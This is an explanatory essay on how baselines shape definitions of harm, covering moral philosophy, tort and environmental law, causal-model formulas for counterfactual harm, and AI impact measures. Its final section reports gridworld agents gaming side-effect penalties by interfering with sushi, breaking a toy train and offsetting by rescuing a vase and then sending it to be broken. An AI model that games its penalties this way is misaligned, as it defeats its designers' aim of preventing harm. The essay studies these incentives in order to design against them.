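# Status quo baselines in definitions of harm, from AI impact measures to manipulation law

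## What a baseline is and why definitions of harm need one

A baseline is the state, action or standard with which people compare an outcome to decide whether there was harm or influence, and how much. Definitions of harm need one because saying that an act harmed someone means comparing the outcome with something else. The term is used in moral philosophy, in tort and environmental law, in the cost-benefit analysis of regulations, and in research on artificial intelligence (AI), where engineers want a formula for the damage a machine does while it carries out a task. Claims about manipulation, deception and coercion also need a baseline. For example, someone who says "He talked her into it" is assuming something about what she would have wanted if he had kept quiet.

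Philosophers call an account of harm comparative if it says that you harm someone when you leave them worse off than they are in some contrast case. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, calls this contrast case the "baseline". Comparative accounts are commonly thought the most promising, but Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's criticism of all such accounts.

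### One river, several answers

Suppose a factory opens on a river and discharges 8 units of waste in its first year. The river carried 20 units the year before. Without the factory, it would have carried only 18 this year, because a farm upstream cut back on fertiliser. With the factory, it carries 26. Other factories on this river and nearby rivers typically discharge 10 units each, and the legal limit is 5 per factory.

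Did the factory harm the river?

| Compare the 26 units with | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the river last year (starting state) | 20 | 6 units worse |
| the river with no factory (inaction) | 18 | 8 units worse |
| the river if the factory had fitted a filter that halves its waste (another counterfactual) | 22 | 4 units worse |
| the river if the factory had discharged what its neighbours do (prevailing practice) | 28 | 2 units better |
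| the river if the factory had kept to the legal limit (norm) | 23 | 3 units worse |

People could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the harm. A different discharge would change the verdicts again. If the factory had discharged 1 unit, the river would have carried 19, which is less than last year and well within the legal limit, but 1 unit more than it would have carried without the factory.

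### The kinds of baseline

A *starting-state baseline* is how things stood before the person or system acted. It is appealing because people can measure it, but the comparison also includes changes that the person or system didn't cause. In the river example, the farm's improvement of 2 units hides a quarter of the factory's waste. In Immerman's medical case, a doctor treats a patient who is getting steadily worse, and the treatment only slows the decline. The patient is worse off than before the treatment, so by this baseline the doctor did harm, which is plainly wrong. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant.

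Some writers still defend the starting state as the baseline, and some cases support them. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, two fires that started separately joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If the test for harm is what would otherwise have happened, whoever lit the first fire did no harm, because the house would have burned anyway. That person did do harm under a historical test, because the house was standing before the fire helped to destroy it. Perry prefers the historical test for deciding whether there was harm, but allows that courts should often set compensation by what would otherwise have happened. More recently, Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defended a historical baseline as part of the view that to harm people is to cause them to be worse off.

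A *counterfactual baseline* is what would have happened had the agent done some specified alternative instead. In one kind, the *inaction baseline*, the agent does nothing throughout or is never deployed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies this baseline to AI. Its "baseline value" is how well things go, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deploys the agent, and any result below that is detrimental. The narrower *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened had the agent done nothing at its latest step, given everything it did before. For a factory that has been discharging for months, this is what would happen if it shut its valve today.

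Doing nothing is not the same as nothing changing. American agencies assess proposed regulations under federal guidance called Circular A-4, and GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with a proposed revision. Both encourage agencies to use a "no-action" baseline, and both treat it as a forecast of the world without the rule, with allowance for how markets will evolve, how other regulations will change and how far firms comply. (The revision took effect in 2024, but the White House budget office withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records.)

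The alternative does not have to be inaction. According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the natural comparison is a placebo for the harm a medicine does, and the standard clinical policy for a negligent medical decision. The paper calls the chosen alternative the default action. Most formal definitions of harm require someone to choose a default of this kind.

A *prevailing-practice baseline* is what people, firms or systems in the same position commonly do. A *norm-based baseline* is what the agent ought to have done, or what the affected person was entitled to, under a stated moral, legal or professional standard. One can turn either into a counterfactual, as the table does ("if the factory had discharged what its neighbours do"). The baselines differ in where the alternative comes from, since finding the 10 units takes a survey of the neighbours and finding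 the 5 takes a reading of the law.

People easily confuse what is usual with what is acceptable, partly because the word "normal" covers both. Intuitions about what is normal mix the average with the ideal, according to *Folk Judgments of Normality*. So someone who says "the factory's discharge is normal" may mean that it is typical or that it is acceptable, and may not know which.

Under a norm-based baseline, an act can count as harm even when it counts as an improvement under the others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose analysis Perry examines, imagined a doctor who leaves a patient better off than before but, through negligence, less well than she should have. Feinberg says that she harmed him, but he noticed that this follows only if we compare the patient's condition with how he would have been if she had done what she should have, rather than if she had merely not done what she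 did.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the world's poor by imposing unfair international rules. His baseline is a minimally just set of institutions. In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, Patten supposes that 18 million people a year die of poverty-related causes under the actual order, and that 2 million would die under fair rules. Measured against that baseline, the actual order causes 16 million deaths a year. Patten thinks the 2 million is too low, because fair trade rules would not stop governments from neglecting their own poor. If the just baseline is instead defined by its outcome, as a world where nobody needlessly falls below some minimum, then all avoidable poverty counts as harm by definition. Patten objects that the modest-sounding rule "do no harm" then relies on a strong, unstated moral premise.

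A baseline of doing one's duty faces an objection too. A parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack a toddler, and injures the dog's shoulder. The parent did what a parent ought to do, so this baseline implies that the dog was not harmed, despite its injury. Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent, and prefers a baseline in which the agent does nothing to the one affected. That seems right about the dog, but less obviously right about the patient, who has a complaint against the doctor whether or not we call what happened harm.

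"Status quo" is a looser term than any of these. A *status quo baseline* is any baseline taken from how things now are, which can mean the present state, its undisturbed continuation or common practice. For the river these are 20, 18 and 28 units, so judging the factory "against the status quo" does not settle whether it made the river worse. Environmental law separates at least some of these meanings. Annex IV of the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as amended in 2014, requires an assessment of a large project to describe the current state of the environment, which it calls the "baseline scenario", and separately how that state would probably evolve without the project. The assessment must also cover the reasonable alternatives that the developer studied and take account of official environmental protection objectives. It includes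 other existing projects because their effects add to the damage, and nothing in the annex invites a developer to defend a project by comparing it with more harmful ones nearby.

### Causal models, policies and reward functions

Nobody can measure the 18 directly in the river. It comes from a causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for how each one depends on its causes. Richens and colleagues use a structural causal model, in which arrows run from causes to effects, a function determines each variable from its direct causes, and "noise" terms represent whatever the model leaves unexplained.

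A model of the river needs only one rule, that the load equals waste from other sources plus waste from the factory. To find the inaction baseline, we infer from the actual load of 26 and the factory's discharge of 8 that other sources contributed 18. We then set the discharge to zero and keep the 18 fixed, which gives a baseline load of 18. This result depends on the rule. If a dirtier firm would have taken the site in the factory's place and discharged 12 units, the river would have carried 30, so the factory reduced the load by 4. As Richens and colleagues stress, outcome data alone cannot settle which model is right. In medicine, one can at least compare patients who got the drug with patients who did not, but here there is only one river to observe.

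Two other terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and training pushes the system towards a high total. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose what to do in each situation. It can specify a single action or give probabilities for several. If software ran the factory's valves, the reward might be tonnes of product, and the policy would map sensor readings to valve settings. An inaction policy would leave the valves shut whatever the sensor readings were.

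### Distance and weight

Choosing a baseline does not finish the job. One also has to say how to measure the distance from it, and how much that distance matters compared with everything else. These are separate choices, and arguments about harm often slide from one to another. The clearest statement comes from work on impact measures, which are penalties for an AI agent that changes its environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

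r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent brings about, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them and β is the weight on that distance.

An impact measure with a reasonable baseline can still fail if it measures distance from that baseline badly. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system running a chemical plant that can use various reactions, each with its own waste products. The designers penalise the mass of waste compared with an idle plant. Some of the waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic. Since only mass counts, the system has reason to choose a reaction that produces a little waste, mostly toxic, over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty does not help, because a high weight shuts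 the plant down and a low one may still let it release toxic waste. The river example has the same problem, because it never specified what the "8 units" measured.

The distance from a baseline can also depend on the direction of change. Some of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues compare count only losses, while others count any change. Under a rule that penalises any change, a factory that took 8 units out of the river would receive the same penalty as one that put 8 in. Counting only losses requires choosing whose interests define a loss. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of a parent who refuses a child ice cream. Whether the child is worse off depends on whether one uses the parent's idea of the child's good or the child's own.

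The weight sets how heavily a given distance from the baseline is penalized. Krakovna and colleagues want a penalty large enough that a robot walks around a vase but small enough that it still breaks eggs when asked to make an omelette. A court and a regulator could likewise agree that a factory added 8 units to a river that would otherwise have carried 18, but disagree about whether 8 units justify closing the factory.

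Measuring how bad a shortfall is can require a second reference point. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things below the baseline, but as Marklund and colleagues remark, nobody would call that a catastrophe. They therefore add an "orthogonal value", roughly the value of a world arranged without regard to what people want. If B is the baseline value and O is the orthogonal value, a result with value V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, when V ≤ B − η(B − O). In their toy example, B is about 7.8 and O is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has destroyed about half of the baseline value (η ≈ 0.5).

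### Who chooses

The philosopher Alastair Norcross comes close to declining to choose a baseline. On his view, which Eggleston sets out and rejects in *Some Acts Really Harm*, no act harms a person full stop; it is only better or worse for them than particular alternatives. The table for the river would then be the complete answer. But a judge has to find for one side, and an engineer has to put a particular s′ into the formula. Comparing the options two at a time may not yield a ranking either. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct a case with three tuberculosis treatments in which B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and C is more harmful than A.

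Someone has to choose the baseline, and often it is the party being judged. Under the European directive, the developer picks which alternatives to study. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI companies variously compare a new model's risks with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Given the same choice, the factory's owner would presumably use the neighbours as the baseline.

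For any definition of harm, manipulation, deception or coercion, it is worth asking who chose the baseline, on what grounds, and what it leaves out. Every baseline in the river example leaves something out. If the neighbours set the standard, the first 10 units from each factory aren't counted, and if the law sets it, the first 5 aren't. Comparing with last year credits the factory with an improvement that came from the farm. Even comparing with no factory at all leaves out whatever the factory could cheaply have done for the river and didn't.

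## Harm as being worse off than some alternative

The most widely accepted definition of harm uses a counterfactual baseline. An act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Richens and colleagues turn it into a formula and cite Feinberg's work of the 1980s as one source of the account. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) gives a more exact version, in which an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of the event. The closest such world is the one most like ours.

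On the comparative account, something can harm a person without anyone being to blame. Earthquakes can harm people, and so can a justified shot in self-defence. The philosopher Ben Bradley points out that a boulder that falls on you harms you in the same way as one that somebody pushed. But Bradley rejected the account in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) because he thought two kinds of case posed serious problems for it. He found no rival that did better, called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, think the comparative account and its main competitor are both probably false. On the competing account, to harm people is to cause them to be in a bad state.

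### A death that was coming anyway

In one of Bradley's cases, Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him if he had still been alive. Batman would have died even without the heart attack, so on the comparative account it did him no harm, which is very hard to believe. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

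Courts have also had to decide which alternative to compare an injury with. In *Dillon v. Twin States Gas and Electric Co.*, a 1932 New Hampshire case, a falling boy touched the company's live wire and died. The court reasoned that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company had taken from him a life too short to be worth any money.

Hanna answers that preemption cases involve a different kind of harm. The comparative account concerns overall harm, but an event that does no overall harm may still do *pro tanto* harm, meaning harm in some respect. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use causal models to give a more direct answer in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They observe that theories of causation ran into the same problem and largely solved it by removing the suspected cause while holding some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman,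 since he was already dead when it hit him. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if we compare his death with his being alive, it harmed him.

Richens and colleagues get a similar result by counting only some of the causal paths from an act to its outcome. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. They measure the harm Alice did directly by ignoring the path on which her theft prevents Eve's.

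They also show that ignoring such a path is not always right. Suppose Alice takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two stories have the same causal model with different labels, yet it is natural to think that Alice harmed Bob in the first and not in the second. Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous between direct harm and total harm. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever picks the paths gets an extra way to tailor the result. Their objection is reasonable, because the paths in the shooting case are chosen to fit the intuition about harm that the definition was supposed to explain.

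### Golf clubs that never arrived

In Bradley's other case, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them for himself. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them.

Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, tries to save the account by looking at how close the better outcome was to happening. If Robin was all but certain to get the clubs, and it took an intervention to stop him, we tend to call the intervention a harm. If he would have needed an intervention to get them, we tend to call its omission a failure to benefit. In Klocksiem's own example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Klocksiem thinks Archie was probably never going to hand it over.

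Hanna replies that this depends on why Archie changed his mind. If he kept the hat out of selfishness, perhaps he would have kept it anyway. But if he kept it because a fashion critic mocked it and made him worry that Jughead wouldn't like it, he might well have given Jughead the hat otherwise. In that case, the account does imply that he harmed Jughead.

Hanna accepts this, and accepts that Batman harms Robin a little. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, just as a thief harms a patient by stealing medicine on its way to them. But the Joker prevents the benefit only because Batman changes his mind, so if the Joker's interference harms Robin, Batman's decision does too. Hanna suspects that people who resist this conclusion are confusing harm with wrongdoing.

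I find this logically hard to fault, but it makes harm very common and often unimportant. Hanna admits this, and doubts that we always have a strong reason to avoid harming. A regulator who wants the word "harm" to trigger a duty or a penalty can't accept that so easily. Klocksiem later tried another solution, distinguishing the existence of a harm from someone's doing harm, but a reply called *Doing Harm* raises three sets of problems for that too.

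Formal definitions usually handle the golf club example by choosing the baseline to suit the case. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, Richens and colleagues use her keeping them as the baseline, so they find no harm when she keeps them. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the baseline is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing bad outcomes in systems made of many AI agents, similarly uses duties to decide which omissions count as causes. This fits ordinary judgement well, but it makes the verdict depend on norms, which the comparative account was supposed to keep out.

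### Harm without a comparison

One could also define harm without comparison. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, considers acts that determine who will exist. Suppose a couple conceive a child now, knowing that it will have a painful disease, when they could have waited a few months and had a healthy one. The child is not worse off than it would have been, because if they had waited, a different child would have been born. If the act nonetheless harms the child, harm does not require making anyone worse off. In later work, Harman proposed that one harms people by causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death.

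In Shiffrin's example, as Beckers and colleagues retell it, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Shiffrin counts this as harm, though Betty is far better off than if Veronica had left her to drown.

The trouble with this approach is that people can be harmed without ending up in a bad state. Richens and colleagues give the example of a lottery winner who has half the money stolen. The thief has arguably harmed the winner, although having half a jackpot is not bad. They add that calling some states intrinsically bad seems to require a level of wellbeing below which states count as bad. That level is also a baseline, but it doesn't change with the alternatives. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* therefore counts both a loss of wellbeing over time and the presence of ill-being as harm. The theft counts as harm under the first test, which uses a starting-state baseline,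 and the diseased child's case counts under the second.

### Harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson keep the comparison but let the user choose what to compare with. Suppose an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, with outcome *y*. The default action is *ā*, and *U* is a number for how good the result is for the person affected. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

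where the sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default might have produced. (With continuous outcomes it becomes an integral.) In words, one uses what actually happened to work out what kind of case this was, asks how the default would have gone in that same case, and counts the shortfall. The "max" discards cases in which the default would have gone worse. Those count towards the benefit, *b*, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

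Any difference between two utilities is a gain or a loss. Averaging over cases therefore gives what Richens and colleagues call the harm-benefit trade-off:

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

An agent that maximises expected utility will always accept one more unit of expected harm for one more unit of expected benefit. That is a problem if we think, as doctors are supposed to, that avoiding harm comes first.

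"Counterfactual Harm" compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Out of 100 patients, Treatment 1 cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 live. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills the other 20 through an allergic reaction, so the survival rate is 80% with either treatment.

If survival scores 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that a patient who would have lived under the default dies. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its expected harm compared with no treatment is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients. If the allergy is unrelated to who can survive the disease, 10 of them would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

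If treatment 1 is the default instead, leaving patients untreated loses the 30 whom treatment 1 would have saved. Treatment 2 still kills 20, and if those deaths are independent of the outcomes under treatment 1, 80% of those patients, or 16, would have survived under treatment 1.

| Default action | Action taken | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Change in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
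| No treatment | Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | No treatment | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The patients and the drugs are the same in every row. Treatment 2's expected harm goes from 0.1 to 0.16 only because the default differs.

Survival rates alone don't determine these numbers. If half of all patients survive untreated and 80% survive on a drug, the share of all patients who die from the drug but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. We get 0 for treatment 1 because we know how it works, and 0.1 for treatment 2 because we assume that the allergy strikes independently. From survival rates alone, the 0.16 could also be anything from 0 to 0.2.

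The 0.3 applies in an example from Richens and colleagues, where a doctor with a duty to give treatment 1 gives nothing, and a passing bystander with no such duty also gives nothing. The doctor's default is treatment 1, so the expected harm is 0.3 before anyone knows how the patient will do. Once the patient has died, the harm is 0.6, the chance that treatment 1 would have worked. The bystander's default is to do nothing, so the bystander's harm is 0, even if we think badly of someone who walks past.

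### Paying to avoid harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximise *U − λh*, where *λ* is the weight on harm. Penalising harm can lead to different choices from penalising risk. Suppose Alice has $80 in the stock market and expects it to return $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can resize the investment to up to 20 times its current size, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever weight it puts on variance. It resizes or cancels the investment instead, because it treats the market's ups and downs as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the weight on harm is high enough.

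They also applied the method to a model of how doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole affect symptoms, built from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with *λ* at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, a small increase in effect brings a large increase in harm. Giving up 2% of the effect removed 90% of the expected harm, and giving up 0.2% removed half.

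"Harm" here means ending up with worse symptoms than with no drug, and side effects don't count. The 90% figure depends on the model as well as the trials.

Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud doubt that doctors should use this kind of harm to make decisions. Their *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) defines "interventionist" harm, which compares only average outcomes under each treatment. They warn that when the outcome is death, the counterfactual approach will in general lead to policies under which more people die. For example, if treatment 2 improved slightly and saved 81 patients in 100, it would still kill 9 or 10 who would have lived untreated. An agent with *λ* above about 0.11 would therefore choose treatment 1, and one more patient in every 100 would die.

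Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but in their example this leads to no extra deaths. The example therefore doesn't show whether doctors would favour it if one more patient died as a result. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings, which would limit the dispute to hard cases like this one.

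### Harm against a default level of wellbeing

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, *d*, which is a level of wellbeing. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the person's actual utility is lower than *d*.
- H2: there is an alternative such that the event, rather than that alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The event *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a third:

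- H3: the alternative would not really have turned out worse for the person than what happened.

H3 can matter because H2 allows some facts to be held fixed, as in the Batman case. In the golf clubs case, Batman does not harm Robin because H1 is not met. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so *d* is the utility of not having them, and he is not below it. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years, and Batman had bought him a set at the start of every season, *d* would plausibly be higher and Batman would have harmed him.

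The same analysis applies when Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The waiter's utility is 1 with the tip and 0 without it. H2 holds in every country, because Batman's decision caused the utility of 0. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, so Beckers and colleagues set *d* at 1. The waiter's utility is below *d*, so Batman harmed him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, *d* is 0, so the waiter's utility is not below *d* and Batman did not harm him. The waiter loses the same money in both places. This *d* is a prevailing-practice baseline because it depends on what other customers do.

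Their example of a self-driving car shows what H3 adds. The car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. It could alert Bob, the driver, but it is designed on the assumption that he needs 10 seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, and *d* is 1.

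H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because Bob would be unhurt if we removed the swerve but held fixed the fact that the car did not hit the vehicle, so the swerve harmed him. But if the car had really done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle and Bob would have scored 0, so H3 fails. The manufacturer can therefore admit to harm, deny strict harm, and argue that the harm was justified.

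Bob disagrees, saying that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back safely. If we add "alert Bob" to the list of options and assume he is right about his driving, H3 also holds, so the car strictly harmed him. The same disagreement appears with a default action. Bob's total harm is 0 if the default is doing nothing and 0.5 if it is alerting him. The result therefore depends a good deal on who writes the list of options, and here the manufacturer wrote it when it settled on 10 seconds.

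Richens and colleagues think H2 classifies too many acts as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so he dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, so by H1 and H2 the officer harmed him. H3 doesn't change this verdict, because the soldier would have been just as badly off if the officer had tried to save him. This seems a real drawback of holding facts fixed. The method gives the right answer about Batman by considering a situation that would never have come about, but in some cases what matters is that the situation would never have come about.

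### The doctor who follows the guidelines

Richens and colleagues mention following clinical guidelines as a possible default action. Beckers and colleagues also object that, under this default, no doctor who follows the guidelines could ever harm anyone, because comparing an action with itself always gives zero harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. A default utility avoids this problem, since it need not be the utility of any particular action.

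Richens and colleagues reply that they never called the default action harmless. It is harmless compared with itself, but this is trivially true, just as a drug has no effect compared with the same drug. The default is "merely a comparative baseline" and need not be the morally preferable action. To determine whether the prescription harmed the patient, it should be compared with no treatment. In their own, nearly identical example, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of the allergy. The harm is above zero when the baseline is no treatment.

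I think the reply answers the objection as stated. Whether the medicine hurt the patient and whether the doctor left the patient worse off than following the guidelines would have are separate questions, and they need different defaults. For a charge of negligence, zero may even be the right answer to the second question, though what the law requires of a careful doctor is a further matter. But it would be wrong to take that zero as an answer to the first question and tell the family that the patient came to no harm.

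But the reply is hard to reconcile with what they say about golf clubs, where the choice between the two defaults depends on whether Alice has an ethical obligation to hand the clubs over. So the default is sometimes a moral standard after all, and the formula gives us no way to determine when.

Default utilities have a similar problem. In another of their examples, Bob has $1, Alice hacks his credit card and steals some amount *K*, and Eve gives him *K*, so he ends up with $1. If the default utility *d* is the utility of having $1, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To count the whole theft as harm, *d* has to be at least 1 + *K*, so the more Alice steals, the more money Bob must have been entitled to expect. There is no reason to choose that *d* except to get the desired answer.

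### Leaving the default open

Neither team gives a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, just as medical researchers must choose what to compare a drug with. Beckers and colleagues call this flexibility an advantage, because reasonable people disagree about harm and the default shows where they disagree. For example, if people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life, they can attribute the disagreement to different values of *d*. Or suppose an AI system that is more accurate than human doctors overall misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would probably have happened under a human doctor. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy available, and compares the death only with other outcomes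 possible under that policy.

Leaving the default open is useful for stating a disagreement, and better than hiding one side's baseline inside the word "harm". But it doesn't settle the disagreement, and some uses of the definition need a default chosen in advance. An agent that maximises *U − λh*, for example, can't start until someone has specified the default *ā*. Leaving the default open also brings the definitions close to Norcross's view that acts are only better or worse than particular alternatives.

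Recent technical work mostly uses whatever default suits the application. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses an AI tool with the same expert working alone. The tool does harm only when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so mistakes the expert would have made alone don't count. The user sets a limit on how often such harm may happen on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm an AI agent expects from a decision against a baseline decision that turned out harmless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) prefers the default utility and proposes it as a starting point for safety specifications that engineers could check against a model of the world, though they would still have to specify *d*.

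Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise an algorithm in proportion to the share of people who do worse than under a reference action. In their opening example, four patients each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery at only the first point gives 29 and leaves a patient worse off a quarter of the time. Medication is a sensible reference because surgery is the more aggressive option, but if surgery were the reference, it would be harmless by definition and medication would be the risky choice. Li and colleagues allow the reference to be fixed beforehand or taken from an existing policy.

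A default taken from existing policy can also change, as in an invented tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud. Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant infection. At least half do better than they would have untreated, so strong antibiotics become the standard of care. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half do better than they would have on strong antibiotics, so weak antibiotics become the new standard. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients are now worse off than if they had not been treated, so the three options, including no treatment, rank in a circle.

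The result depends on counting the patients who gain or lose, however small the change for each. Richens and colleagues instead weigh gains and losses by utility. The harm-benefit trade-off then rules out the circle, because expected utility never falls if each new standard brings at least as much expected benefit as harm compared with the last. But each comparison still starts from the current standard, so a treatment that is no worse than a bad standard will pass.

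## Side effects of AI agents, measured against doing nothing

Penalizing an agent for harm requires a default action to compare its behaviour with, and researchers who study side effects have usually chosen the simplest one, doing nothing. Side effects arise because training by reward gives an agent no reason to preserve anything the reward leaves out. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then need others for scratched floors and spilt paint, and they would probably forget something. An impact measure replaces this list with a single penalty for changing the world. At each time step *t*, the agent receives r − β · d(s; s′), where d measures the difference between the actual state s_t and the baseline state s′_t, both of which can change from one step to the next.

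Researchers did most of this work between 2017 and 2021 in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agents were much simpler than today's, but that makes it easy to see which baseline causes which failure.

### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Early methods used a starting-state baseline, which works well if only the agent changes the environment. To show what happens when other things change it too, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end eats it. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi.

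Nothing can restore the starting state once someone has eaten the sushi, so the agent scores higher if it steps into the dish's square and takes the sushi off the belt before anyone eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested an agent that received a penalty for any departure from the features of the starting state, including the position of a toy train running round a track. The agent broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

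### The vase that goes back on the belt

An inaction baseline removes this problem because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed a version in 2017, defined inaction as never switching the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues instead used an agent that stays on but chooses a "do nothing" action at every step.

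This baseline creates a different bad incentive. In another of their gridworlds, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off, and an episode lasts 20 steps. To see what goes wrong, suppose that the agent also loses 1 point at every step where the vase's position or condition differs from the baseline. (That penalty is simpler than the real ones.)

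1. In the baseline nobody touches the vase, and it breaks at step 5.
2. The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 3 and collects its 50 points.
3. If it then leaves the vase alone, the vase stays whole, while the baseline vase is first on the belt and then in pieces. The agent loses a point at each of the 18 steps from 3 to 20, and ends with 32.
4. If it instead puts the vase back at step 5, and the vase breaks at step 8, both worlds contain a broken vase from then on. The agent loses only 5 points, for steps 3 to 7, and ends with 45.

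So the agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then sending the vase off to be broken, which researchers call offsetting. A heavier penalty makes the problem worse. At 3 points a step, saving the vase for good scores −4, less than ignoring it would, while rescuing it and then sending it off to be broken still scores 35.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed the stepwise inaction baseline as a remedy. It replaces only the latest step with inaction, so the agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and cannot cancel that penalty by undoing the change later.

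On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at the latest step would not have prevented it. Inaction rollouts address this by simulating two futures at each step, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both. Turner and his co-authors compare the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, giving less weight to more distant ones.

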